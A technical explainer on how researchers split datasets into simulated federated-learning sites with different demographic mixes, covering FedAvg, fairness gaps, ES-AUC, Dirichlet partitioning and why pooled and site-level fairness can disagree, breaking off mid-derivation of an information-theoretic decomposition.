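# Simulated federated learning with demographic differences between sites, and what the split means for measuring fairness

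## Federated learning, fairness gaps and differences between sites

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on records held by several organisations, such as hospitals, without pooling the records. Each organisation, or site, trains the model on its own computers, and a central server combines the results. Like any model, one trained this way can work worse for some demographic groups than for others. Studying this problem requires data that come from many sites and include sex, race or language, and such data are scarce. Researchers therefore usually split one dataset into artificial sites and choose how many members of each group each site receives.

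### One round of federated averaging

The basic training method is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues proposed in 2017. In each round, the server sends the current global model to all the sites or a sample of them. Each site trains the model on its own records for a few passes, which produces a slightly different version at each site. The sites send back their versions' parameters (the numbers that make up the model) but keep their records. The server then averages each parameter across the versions to get the global model for the next round.

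The average is a weighted one. With k sites, where site i holds nᵢ records and returns parameters θᵢ, and n is the total number of records, Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, write the update as

θ(new) = (n₁/n)·θ₁ + (n₂/n)·θ₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·θₖ

Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If they return values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 for a parameter, its new value is 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.44. An unweighted average would give 0.50.

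FedAvg uses these weights so that it aims at the same target as ordinary training on pooled data. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. When each site's average loss is weighted by nᵢ/n, the sum is the average loss over all n records, with every patient counting once. FedAvg only approximates pooled training, because the sites' versions of the model drift apart during local training. The target doesn't take demographic groups into account, and Ezzeldin and colleagues point out that if training at the largest sites produces biased models, the weighting passes that bias on to the global model. Some fairness methods therefore change the weights.

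The number and type of sites also matter. *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cross-silo from cross-device learning. Cross-silo learning typically involves tens to hundreds of sites, such as hospitals or companies, that each have a lot of data and are always available. Cross-device learning involves far more participants with little data each, such as phones that can take part only while charging. The people at risk also differ. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) notes that a phone's owner both supplies the data and is affected by the model, whereas a hospital uses the model to make decisions about its patients. Researchers have studied fairness between demographic groups mostly in the cross-silo setting.

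### How sites can differ

Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) across sites when every site's records look like random draws from one common distribution. Shuffling a dataset and dealing it out like cards produces such a split. Any other division is non-i.i.d., a label that covers very different situations. Taik and colleagues list dataset size, outcome labels, features and demographic composition among the things that vary between sites. The relation between features and outcome can vary too. In hospital terms:

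- Group proportions: 60% of one hospital's patients are Black, against 10% at another.
- Outcome prevalence: half the patients at a referral centre have glaucoma, against one in twenty at a community clinic.
- Features or equipment: one hospital has a newer eye scanner, and its images are sharper.
- The relation between features and outcome: two hospitals apply different diagnostic cut-offs, so the same scan carries the label "glaucoma" at one and "healthy" at the other.
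- Size: one hospital contributes 40,000 records and another 900.

Unlike with the other differences, sites can differ in size and still draw from the same distribution. Size matters because FedAvg weights each site's model by its number of training examples.

A little probability helps to keep the rest apart. Write a for demographic group, x for features and y for outcome. The distribution of records at any site factors as

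P(a, x, y) = P(a) · P(x | a) · P(y | x, a)

Demographic skew, in the strict sense, is a difference between sites in P(a) alone. Sites have a within-group difference when either of the other two factors differs, so that people of the same group have different features or outcomes depending on the site. An artificial split can easily produce skew without any within-group difference, while real hospitals tend to differ in several ways at once.

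Demographic skew alone changes how common an outcome is at each site. If a disease affects 60% of group A and 30% of group B at every hospital, its prevalence is 54% at a hospital where 80% of patients are from group A and 36% at one where 20% are, although nobody's risk depends on the hospital. Someone who saw only the two prevalence figures could wrongly conclude that patients from the same group are at higher risk at the first hospital.

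### Three fairness gaps

Most studies in this field measure fairness with gaps between groups in how often a yes-or-no model predicts "yes". Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model flags a patient as ill and Y = 1 that the patient really is ill. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. For groups A and B:

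demographic parity gap = | P(Ŷ=1 | A) − P(Ŷ=1 | B) |

equal opportunity gap = | TPR(A) − TPR(B) |

equalized odds gap = the larger of | TPR(A) − TPR(B) | and | FPR(A) − FPR(B) |

An invented example with 100 patients in each group shows how far the three can diverge.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 40 | 14 |
| Ill, missed | 10 | 6 |
| Healthy, flagged | 15 | 8 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 35 | 72 |
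| Share flagged | 55% | 22% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |

The demographic parity gap is 33 percentage points, the equal opportunity gap 10 and the equalized odds gap 20. Half of group A has the disease, compared with a fifth of group B, and this difference accounts for most of the demographic parity gap. A perfect model would flag exactly the people with the disease, so its demographic parity gap would still be 30 points, while the other two gaps would be zero. In medicine, a large demographic parity gap is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless the groups have similar rates of illness.

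Papers use different rules to extend these formulas to more than two groups. *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on glaucoma detection, subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest. Heilmann and colleagues compare each group with everyone outside it and keep the largest difference. If a model flags 50%, 40% and 30% of three equally large groups, the highest-minus-lowest rule gives a gap of 20 points and the one-against-the-rest rule gives 15. Ezzeldin and colleagues use two groups and subtract the privileged group's rate from the disadvantaged group's, keeping the sign, so a negative value means the disadvantaged group fares worse.

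The abbreviation "EOD" means different things in different papers. Ezzeldin and colleagues use it for equal opportunity difference, as does *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a medical benchmark. Heilmann and colleagues use it for equalized odds difference. The meaning varies even among papers on the same disease. Much of *FairFedMed* concerns glaucoma, as does *Addressing Bias in VLMs for Glaucoma Detection Without Protected Attribute Supervision* (2025), which uses EOD for "equalized-odds distance". The model in the table above has an EOD of 10 under one definition and 20 under the other, so EOD values from different papers cannot safely be compared without checking how each paper defines the term.

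### AUC and equity-scaled AUC

The three gaps all depend on a threshold, the score above which the model classifies a patient as ill. Medical papers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) instead, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* explains AUC as the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A group AUC is calculated within one demographic group.

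Equity-scaled AUC (ES-AUC) folds the overall figure and the group figures into one number. *FairCLIP* (2024), another paper on glaucoma, defines it as

ES-AUC = AUC / (1 + Σₐ | AUC − AUCₐ |)

where the sum runs over the groups and AUCₐ is the AUC of group a. If every group's AUC equals the overall AUC, the denominator is 1 and nothing changes. Otherwise the score falls. The values must go in as fractions, so 0.746 and not 74.6.

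Li and colleagues report ES-AUC without printing a formula, but their numbers fit the overall AUC divided by one plus the sum of the absolute differences between the overall and group AUCs. One of their FedAvg results for race has an overall AUC of 74.6% and group AUCs of 81.5% for Asian, 78.6% for Black and 71.9% for White patients. As proportions, the differences from the overall AUC are 0.069, 0.040 and 0.027, which add up to 0.136. The formula gives 0.746 / 1.136 = 0.657, which matches the reported ES-AUC of 65.7%.

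Other papers use different denominators. *Fair Distillation* (2024) divides the sum by the number of groups, and *FairMedFM* (2024) replaces it with the standard deviation of the group AUCs. For the same four numbers, these versions give about 71.4 and 71.7 respectively. A six-point gap between two papers' ES-AUCs may therefore come only from the choice of denominator. The plain sum also tends to penalise attributes with many categories more heavily, because each extra group can only add to the denominator.

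Random variation also lowers ES-AUC, because the metric penalizes absolute differences in AUC, whichever direction they go. As a result, the mean ES-AUC over several runs can be lower than the ES-AUC calculated from the mean AUCs. For example, one *FairCLIP* table reports an overall AUC of 81.19 and AUCs of 81.64, 80.59 and 70.62 for the language groups, averaged over three training runs. These averages imply an ES-AUC of 72.7, but the reported mean is 70.12. The likely reason is that the AUC for Spanish speakers varied by about five points between runs, and this variation cancels out in the average AUC but not in the penalty.

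A group AUC compares ill people only with healthy people from the same group. If every score in group B rises by the same amount, B's AUC does not change, but at a fixed threshold the model flags more of B's healthy patients. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* therefore adds a cross-group AUC, the probability that an ill person from one group scores higher than a healthy person from another. ES-AUC captures some of this indirectly because it includes the overall AUC, which compares patients across groups. Li and colleagues prefer ES-AUC to EOD and SPD (statistical parity difference, another name for the demographic parity gap) when an attribute has more than two groups, arguing that those gaps were designed for two. This is a fair reason to report ES-AUC, but the threshold-based gaps are still needed because clinicians act on flags as well as rankings.

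### Pooled gaps and site gaps

With several sites, any of these measures can be computed on all sites' records together, which gives a pooled gap, or on one site's records, which gives a site gap. Many papers call these global and local fairness. The pooled equal opportunity gap compares P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A) with P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, B) over everyone, and the gap at site i also conditions on the patient belonging to site i.

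The pooled gap is calculated from all sites' patients together, so it can differ from the average of the site gaps. If a model detects 90 of 100 ill patients from group A at one hospital and 5 of 10 at another, the pooled true positive rate for that group is 95/110, or 86%, while the average of the two hospitals' rates is 70%. Sites can calculate the pooled gap without sharing patient records. Ezzeldin and colleagues have each site compute its own contribution, then use a cryptographic protocol, secure aggregation, so that the server learns only the total. They also note that pooled and site gaps match when the sites are i.i.d. and can differ greatly when they are not, for instance because opposite gaps at two hospitals cancel in the pool.

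A site gap is still a gap between demographic groups, whereas what Li and colleagues call site fairness means that the model is equally accurate at every site. *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare* (Zhang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between attribute-level and client-level fairness. In its example of the client-level problem, FedAvg reached 68.80% accuracy at one simulated hospital and 54.29% at another on one healthcare dataset. Zhang and colleagues are concerned partly because a hospital that gets a poor model has little reason to stay in the federation.

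A model can be equally accurate at every site and still be much less accurate for some groups than for others. For example, if 90% of patients at every hospital belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the model is right 90% of the time for group A and 60% of the time for group B, its accuracy is 87% at every hospital. The model is perfectly fair by the site standard, despite a gap of 30 percentage points between the groups. In a review of 121 papers, Taik and colleagues found that "fairness" is also used for other things, including rewarding sites in proportion to what they contribute and giving each site a chance to take part in training. Demographic skew is most directly relevant to the gaps between groups.

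### Why researchers simulate sites

Outsiders can rarely measure fairness gaps in a working federation of hospitals. Zhang and colleagues cite the European GDPR and the American HIPAA, privacy laws that make it impractical to gather patient records, and the same laws keep the records from a researcher who wants to compare the sites. Within a federation, the server typically has no access to protected attributes such as race. Public datasets help little. Li and colleagues found that the open medical datasets with demographic labels often lack a full set of attributes and are not divided into federated sites, and Heilmann and colleagues describe real federated data in which sites have conflicting biases as "exceedingly rare". Most of the papers that Taik and colleagues reviewed therefore split up a dataset that someone collected for another purpose. Besides being convenient, splitting data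 from a single hospital lets a researcher change the group proportions from site to site while the scanners and the diagnostic rule stay the same.

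## How a dataset is divided into sites with chosen group proportions

The standard way to split one dataset into sites with different group proportions comes from image recognition, where researchers wanted sites with different mixes of classes, such as cats and trucks. In one of the first FedAvg experiments, McMahan and colleagues sorted images of handwritten digits by class, cut them into blocks and gave each site two blocks, so each site had images of only a few digits. *Modular Federated Learning* (2025), an overview of the field, describes this as too limited for realistic scenarios and presents a more systematic successor, the Dirichlet distribution, which spreads each class over the sites in random shares. According to the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), most researchers still give each site a fixed set of classes, while *Trustworthy Distributed Machine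 Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) counts the Dirichlet method among the most widely used. To study fairness, researchers use the same methods but split by sex, race or age instead of class.

### The Dirichlet method

A Dirichlet distribution generates random lists of shares that add up to 1. Ezzeldin and colleagues use it to spread each demographic group over K sites:

1. Take one group a, such as women.
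2. Draw K shares, p(a,1) to p(a,K), from Dir(α).
3. Send site k the fraction p(a,k) of the group's records.
4. Repeat with a fresh draw for every other group.

The concentration parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. A program draws one list of shares by generating K independent random numbers from a gamma distribution with shape parameter α and dividing each by their total. The shares are nearly equal when α is large, but when α is far below 1, most are close to zero and one or two make up most of the total.

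If the women at each site are chosen at random, their features and outcomes have the same distribution at every site, apart from sampling noise. The method therefore produces demographic skew without systematic differences between sites within the same group.

Each share averages 1/K, and its variance is

(K − 1) / (K²(Kα + 1))

With five sites, a site's average share of a group is 0.20, with a standard deviation of about 0.33 at α = 0.1, 0.21 at α = 0.5 and 0.06 at α = 10. Draws at small α are more lopsided than these standard deviations suggest. A given site receives less than 1% of a given group in about 53% of draws at α = 0.1, about 15% at α = 0.5 and practically none at α = 10.

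How unevenly a group is spread across sites depends on the number of sites, K, as well as on α. The standard deviation of a site's share divided by its mean is √((K − 1)/(Kα + 1)). At α = 0.1 this ratio is 1.6 with five sites and 2.9 with fifty, so the same α produces a more or less uneven split than in a study with a different number of sites.

### The original method and its different α

Ezzeldin and colleagues credit their method to *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), in which Hsu, Qi and Brown split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, across 100 sites of 500 images each. Hsu and colleagues extended work by Yurochkin and colleagues (2019), who had used a single value of α, 0.5. Hsu and colleagues tried eight values, to cover the range from identical sites to sites with one class each.

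Hsu and colleagues draw class proportions for each site from Dir(αp), where p is the class mix they start from, whereas Ezzeldin and colleagues draw each group's shares across the sites. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) attributes the second procedure, with class labels in place of groups, to Yurochkin and colleagues.

The same α produces different amounts of skew under the two procedures. Suppose a third of the records belong to women. If each site draws its own proportions at α = 10, the share of women at a site has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If each group draws its shares over five sites at the same α, the standard deviation is about 9 points. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the range of α that generally produces highly skewed sites, but that range is less reliable for a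 split made with a different procedure.

Drawing by site allows every site to have the same number of records. But because each site's proportions are drawn independently, the total needed from each group may not match the number in the dataset. If the sites need 4,000 women and the dataset has 3,300, the program has to reuse records or depart from the proportions it drew. Drawing by group uses every record exactly once, but the site sizes are random.

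### One setting, three changes

In an invented example, a dataset has 3,300 women and 6,700 men, and 11% of the women and 30% of the men have a positive label. These figures are close to those of Adult, a US census dataset in which the label means an income above $50,000. Three sites receive 70%, 25% and 5% of the women, and 10%, 30% and 60% of the men.

| | Women | Men | All records | Share of women | Positive labels |
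|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 2,310 | 670 | 2,980 | 78% | 15% |
| Site 2 | 825 | 2,010 | 2,835 | 29% | 24% |
| Site 3 | 165 | 4,020 | 4,185 | 4% | 29% |

One setting has changed the proportion of women, the prevalence of the positive label and the size of the site. FedAvg gives the sites weights of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.42, so the site with almost no women has the most influence on the model. Site 3 has only about 18 women with a positive label, which is very few for measuring their true positive rate. If a model trained on this split is less fair than one trained on an i.i.d. split, any of the three changes could be the cause.

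A researcher can make the sites equal in size. For example, three sites could receive 2,000, 1,000 and 300 women, with men added to bring each to about 3,333 records, so that the sites are 60%, 30% and 9% female. Prevalence still ranges from 19% to 28%, which is unavoidable when women and men have different outcome rates. Making prevalence equal would require changing the outcome rate among women or men at some sites, which would introduce a within-group difference.

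Small values of α can produce sites with far more extreme group proportions. Ezzeldin and colleagues report the counts for one split of Adult over five sites at α = 0.1 and another at α = 10. Group 0 makes up 14% of these records.

| | Records, α = 0.1 | Group 0 share | Records, α = 10 | Group 0 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 884 | 30% | 5,090 | 30% |
| Site 2 | 29,967 | 0.4% | 6,571 | 13% |
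| Site 3 | 492 | 85% | 8,239 | 12% |
| Site 4 | 435 | 10% | 6,449 | 9% |
| Site 5 | 4,399 | 95% | 9,828 | 11% |

At α = 0.1, site 2 holds 83% of all records but almost none from group 0, and FedAvg would give it a correspondingly large weight. At α = 10, the share of group 0 still varies from 9% to 30% across sites, although many readers would expect the sites to be nearly identical. The table's caption gives sex as the attribute, but another table in the paper, also for Adult, lists 8,600 women and 17,449 men, so 0 and 1 are safer labels than "women" and "men".

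A small α does not guarantee demographic skew. Each group's shares are drawn independently, so with five sites, the largest share of women and the largest share of men go to the same site in one draw out of five on average. That can produce one very large site with roughly the overall mix and four tiny ones, so the sites differ mostly in size.

### Drawing over group and outcome together

*FAIR-FATE* (Salazar, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) splits the records by both group and outcome label. For each combination of the two, it randomly draws the share of records that each site receives, so two groups and two labels need four separate draws. In the paper's example, ten sites share the records of COMPAS, a dataset on whether US defendants were arrested again within two years. With the concentration parameter at 0.5, one site has about 40% of the white defendants who were not rearrested and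 another has about 10%. The sites also differ in size.

This method makes a group's outcome rate vary between sites. In the invented dataset, 363 women have a positive label and 2,937 do not. If site 1 draws 20% of the positive women and 70% of the others, 3% of its women are positive. If site 3 draws 50% of the positive women and 5% of the others, 55% of its women are positive. Apart from chance variation, women with the same label have the same distribution of features at every site, but the chance that a woman has a positive label depends on the site. Demographic skew and these differences in outcome rates depend on the same parameter, so an experiment that varies only this parameter cannot separate their effects.

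Ezzeldin and colleagues use a more extreme version to test sites that cannot compute a gap between the sexes. Two sites hold only women from Adult and three hold only men, and a Dirichlet draw with α = 0.5 distributes each sex among its sites by income. In their published split, high earners make up 15% and 7% of the women's sites and 64%, 29% and 1% of the men's. The men's sites all have the same sex ratio, so the large differences in their outcome rates come entirely from differences within one group.

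### Setting proportions site by site

In the basic method all sites have the same α, so no site is more likely than another to end up with unusual group proportions. In *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning*, Makhija, Han and colleagues (2024) instead assign five sites α values of 0.1, 0.2, 1, 10 and 0.5, which they consider more realistic. For a binary attribute such as sex, they report male shares of 99%, 95%, 65%, 50% and 90% at these sites.

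The five α values may also affect how many records each site receives. If they are the parameters of one Dirichlet draw, a site's expected share of each group is its α divided by the total of 11.8. The site with α = 10 would then receive about 85% of all records on average, and the site with α = 0.1 less than 1%. If each site has its own draw, the sites' shares of a group do not add up to 1 and need rescaling. The male percentages alone do not show which method was used or how large each site is.

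*Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) combines several values of α in another way. It cuts the training set into as many equal parts as there are values, then divides each part with its own α. The paper applies this to class labels, with sets of five values such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

Researchers can also do without random shares. Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, write out fixed percentages for three sites and a synthetic dataset of 5,000 records:

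| Skew | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 33 / 33 / 34 | 33 / 33 / 34 |
| Medium | 50 / 30 / 20 | 20 / 40 / 40 |
| High | 70 / 10 / 20 | 10 / 80 / 10 |

Anyone can reproduce a fixed table of proportions exactly, and readers can easily see how the sites differ. The sites still end up different sizes, however. If the two groups were equally large, the high-skew sites would have 2,000, 2,250 and 750 records, with group 0 making up 88%, 11% and 67% respectively. A fixed table also represents only one pattern of skew, so repeated runs measure how much results vary with training but not how much they would vary with a different arrangement of sites. *FairFedMed*, the medical benchmark, also varies group proportions across sites.

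A researcher may want sites that differ in several recorded attributes, such as sex, race and language. Drawing proportions for every combination of these quickly produces tiny groups. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (Siomos, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for image properties that would also work for demographic attributes. The method draws one list of preferences per attribute for each site, and the probability that a record goes to a site is proportional to the product of that site's preferences for the record's values. Suppose a site's preferences are 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, and 0.7 for Spanish speakers and 0.3 for English speakers. A Spanish-speaking woman has a score of 0.56 there, and an English-speaking man has a score of 0.06. Dividing each score by the total of that person's scores at all sites gives the probabilities. The method keeps the number of draws small,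 but it does not set the size of the sites or the proportion of any particular combination.

### Splitting by age or race

Some studies sort or divide records directly by a demographic variable. Asad, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction*, create four artificial hospitals from 293 Cleveland Clinic patients. They sort the patients by age and define four overlapping windows: the oldest 60%, the 30th to 70th percentiles, the 20th to 50th percentiles and the youngest 40%. They then randomly draw 95, 83, 44 and 71 patients from these windows, respectively.

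This controls only age, and only loosely, because the windows overlap. Disease prevalence varies with age and by chance because the samples are small, and nothing holds sex or any clinical measurement constant. The overlap also means the same patient can appear at two hospitals, whereas Siomos and colleagues define a simulated federation as a split that assigns every record to exactly one site. Since the four samples add up to 293, each duplicate means that another patient is missing. Each hospital sets aside 20% of its own records for testing, so a patient in one hospital's training data can also be in another's test data, which tends to make the shared model look more accurate than it is.

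The published description is also inconsistent. A table in the paper lists hospitals of 242, 205, 98 and 160 patients, 705 in total. The oldest 60% of 293 patients are only 176 people, so the 242 cannot all be different patients.

*FairFML* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides 7,425 episodes of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest from a North American registry by race or ethnicity, into four sites and into six, and does the same by age. It measures fairness between genders. Across sites, the proportion of White patients ranges from 48.8% to 88.9% in the splits by race, and the mean age ranges from about 60 to about 80 in the splits by age. The proportion of patients who leave hospital in good neurological condition ranges from 7.5% to 12.6%.

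When researchers split a dataset by race or age but measure fairness for gender, they do not set the proportion of women at each site, which varies only as far as gender is correlated with race or age. The split mainly creates differences within each gender, since the women at one site are on average much older than those at another. This may well resemble real hospitals more closely than a split that changes only the number of women, but it is suited to a different question. Zeng and colleagues do something similar with COMPAS, which they split into two sites by age.

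All these methods leave the content of each record unchanged. Benchmarks that flip labels or drop selected records to give each site its own bias change the information in the data about the groups, as well as where the records are.

### Partitioning software

Several open-source packages can split a dataset into sites. FedLab, a framework for federated learning experiments, has a component that stores the index numbers of each site's records. FedLab's *Federated Dataset and DataPartitioner* lists ready-made schemes for common datasets, including Adult, and the component also accepts a researcher's own data. With the index numbers saved, researchers can run two fairness methods on exactly the same sites, and others can rebuild those sites without repeating the random draw. Flower, another framework, provides example code, *Measuring the effects of non-identical data distribution for federated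 visual classification*, that reproduces the accuracy curves of Hsu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of clothing images. Siomos and colleagues released fds, a package that splits a dataset, measures how much the sites differ and runs the training.

Most ready-made schemes were designed for class labels. But a Dirichlet partitioner needs only a column of categories, so a researcher can supply sex or race in place of the label and get the method of Ezzeldin and colleagues. A column that joins the two, with values such as "female, positive", gives the method of Salazar and colleagues. The effect of α depends on whether the software draws shares for each category or proportions for each site, so a researcher should check this before copying a value from a paper.

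### Measuring the skew obtained

Two draws with the same α can give very different sites, so α alone does not determine the split. Hsu and colleagues allowed for this by averaging each result over five draws. Readers of a fairness study also need to know what each site contains, and the most informative way to report this is a table of record counts by site, group and outcome. The table fits on a page if there are tens of sites or fewer. It shows each site's size, group proportions and outcome rates within groups separately, and readers can use it to recompute any summary statistic of the split.

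A common summary of how much sites differ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest amount of "mass" that must move to turn one distribution into another. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) measures the distance between each site's class mix and the overall mix, then averages the distances, weighted by number of records. With two demographic groups, a site's distance is the difference between its share of women and the overall share. In the invented example, the three sites differ from the overall 33% by 45, 4 and 29 points, and the weighted average is about 27 points. Some definitions add the differences for both groups, which doubles the result.

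If a group makes up a fraction p of all records, the weighted average cannot exceed 2p(1 − p), which it reaches when no site has members of both groups. Dividing by this maximum makes datasets with different p comparable and gives the index of dissimilarity, which sociologists use to measure residential segregation. The index is 0.60 for the invented example. For the two Adult splits that Ezzeldin and colleagues printed, it is about 0.94 at α = 0.1 and 0.18 at α = 10.

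Siomos and colleagues average the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their midpoint, over every pair of sites. This average gives a site with 435 records the same weight as one with 29,967, so it can differ considerably from an average weighted by size. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the proportions and ranges from 0 to 1. It reports this distance separately for labels and for site sizes, which is good practice for demographic splits too, because the two often vary together.

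A published divergence score does not replace the counts at each site. Asad and colleagues report Jensen–Shannon divergences between 0.089 and 0.125 for the disease rates of their four hospitals. The two most different rates in their table are 64.4% and 38.8%. For that pair, the standard formula gives about 0.03 with natural logarithms or 0.05 with base 2, both below the reported minimum.

Scores also need a baseline, because even random sites differ by chance. Siomos and colleagues randomly split Pascal VOC, a set of photographs for object detection, and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the visual features of two sets of images. The distance was 52 with five sites and 130 with twenty, because smaller sites look less alike. The same applies to a small demographic group spread over many sites, so a skew score is easier to interpret next to the score of a random split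 with the same site sizes.

A split with a high score may not make training harder. Siomos and colleagues argue that this depends on how well the attribute that separates the sites predicts the outcome. If sex has little to do with a disease or how it appears on a scan, training across sites with very different proportions of women may work almost as well as training across i.i.d. sites.

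## When pooled and site-level fairness disagree

Suppose a model has already scored 2,000 patients, half of them women. It flags 240 of the 1,000 women and 560 of the 1,000 men, so the demographic parity gap is 56% − 24% = 32 percentage points. If a researcher deals these patients out at random to two hospitals, each hospital shows a gap of about 32 points too. But the same patients, with the same predictions, also fit this division:

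| | Women flagged | Men flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 180 of 900 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0 |
| Site B | 60 of 100 (60%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 0 |
| Both sites | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 32 points |

Both site gaps are now zero, but the pooled gap is still 32 points because most of the women go to the hospital where the model flags few people, and most of the men go to the one where it flags many.

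Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, give the example of a college with two departments. One admits 20% of both its male and female applicants, and the other admits 80% of both. Because 90 of 100 women apply to the strict department and 90 of 100 men to the lenient one, the college admits 26% of women and 74% of men. Wang and colleagues also prove that the pooled gap can be arbitrarily large when every site gap is zero, and vice versa. The pooled gap therefore can't, in general, be calculated as a weighted sum of the site gaps.

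### What a new division can change

A fixed model's pooled gap depends only on how many women and men there are and how many of each the model flags. Moving patients between hospitals changes none of these counts, so dividing the same pool differently doesn't change the gap. The same is true of pooled true and false positive rates, which also come from counts over everyone. If a study reports a different pooled gap for each split of the same test records, the splits must have produced different models.

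Site gaps can change, but only under certain divisions. Suppose the researcher assigns each group's records to sites at random, as in a Dirichlet split on sex alone. Group a has n members, of whom the model flags f, and site k receives m of the n. Every member has the same chance, m/n, of landing at site k, so the expected number of flagged members there is f·m/n. Dividing by the m members at the site gives

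expected share flagged at site k = (f·m/n) / m = f/n

This is the group's rate in the pool, and it doesn't depend on m. Since this is true for both groups, the expected signed gap at every site with members of both equals the pooled gap.

In the example, a hospital that received 900 women and 100 men in this way would expect the model to flag 216 of the women (24%) and 56 of the men (56%). At site A in the table, it flags 180 women and 20 men, which is 20% of each group. The table's split therefore requires sending site A mostly women whom the model does not flag, and site B mostly women whom it does. Apart from sampling noise, the pooled and site-level gaps can disagree only if people in the same demographic group differ between sites.

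Demographic skew alone can therefore affect measured fairness in only two ways. It can change the model, because sites with different group proportions train different local versions, although in Ezzeldin and colleagues' experiments the fairness of plain FedAvg barely changes with α. It can also add noise, because a site with few members of a group gives a poor estimate of that group's rate. When papers average the absolute values of the site gaps, chance errors no longer cancel, so the average site gap is larger than the pooled gap and some of this noise looks like unfairness.

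The argument needs adjusting for splits over both group and outcome, such as the one in *FAIR-FATE*, which assign people to sites at random only among those with the same group and label. Each group's true and false positive rates still have the same expected value at every site, so the equal opportunity gap behaves as before. The demographic parity gap behaves differently because it also depends on the share of each group with a positive label, which can vary between sites. In the invented dataset used earlier, 3% of the women at one site had a positive label and 55% at another. A model that flags 70% of positive women and 10% of other women at both sites would flag 12% of all women at the first and 43% at the second.

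ES-AUC is another exception because it depends on a site's overall AUC. Overall AUC compares patients from different groups with each other, so it varies with the group mix even when patients within each group are assigned to sites at random.

### How much skew can add

A short calculation shows how far the pooled gap can move away from the site gaps. Let wₖ be the share of all women who are at site k and mₖ the share of all men. Let rₖ be the rate at which the model flags men at site k, and gₖ the site gap there, counted as the men's rate minus the women's. The pooled rate for men is the sum of mₖ·rₖ and the pooled rate for women is the sum of wₖ·(rₖ − gₖ). Subtracting gives

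pooled gap = Σₖ wₖ·gₖ + Σₖ (mₖ − wₖ)·rₖ

The first sum is the average of the site gaps, weighted by each site's share of all the women. The second arises when women and men are distributed differently across sites. In the 2,000-patient example, the first sum is zero and the second is (0.1 − 0.9) × 20 + (0.9 − 0.1) × 60 = 32 points. The second sum is zero if every site has the same proportions of women and men, or if the model flags men at the same rate at every site.

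The second sum cannot exceed the index of dissimilarity, the measure of segregation introduced earlier, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest site rates rₖ. This is because the differences mₖ − wₖ add up to zero, and the positive ones add up to the index. In the example, the index is 0.8 and the site rates differ by 40 points, which gives exactly 32 points. With the same 40-point difference, segregation could add at most 7 points under the α = 10 split of Adult that Ezzeldin and colleagues reported, and 38 under their α = 0.1 split.

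Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind that doesn't require knowing the site rates. The pooled gap cannot exceed the largest site gap plus a coefficient that depends on how each site's ratio of women to men differs from the overall ratio. The coefficient grows quickly as these ratios diverge. For two equally large sites that are 55% and 45% women, it allows an extra 22 points, while the index of dissimilarity allows at most 10. For the 2,000 patients, it allows 800 points, so the bound rules out nothing. Wang and colleagues use the result to explain why removing bias site by site works when sites are nearly alike and may fail when they are not.

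### Disparity measured in bits

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, analyse the disagreement with information theory. They measure unfairness as the mutual information between the model's prediction and a sensitive attribute such as gender, which is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In a pool that is half women and half men, a random patient's gender has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. If the model flags all the men and none of the women, its prediction reveals the patient's gender, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it flags both at the same rate, knowing the prediction doesn't help to guess gender, and the mutual information is 0.

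With Z for the demographic group, Ŷ for the prediction and S for the site, the pooled disparity is

I(Z;Ŷ) = Σ P(z,ŷ) · log₂ [ P(z,ŷ) / (P(z)·P(ŷ)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of group and prediction. The site disparity, written I(Z;Ŷ|S), applies the same formula within each site and averages the results, weighted by each site's number of records. The pooled disparity is zero exactly when the pool has no demographic parity gap, and the site disparity is zero exactly when no site has one. For the 2,000 patients, the pooled disparity is 0.079 bits and the site disparity is 0.

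Hamman and Dutta then split each quantity into two parts, one of which the two have in common:

pooled disparity = unique + redundant

site disparity = unique + masked

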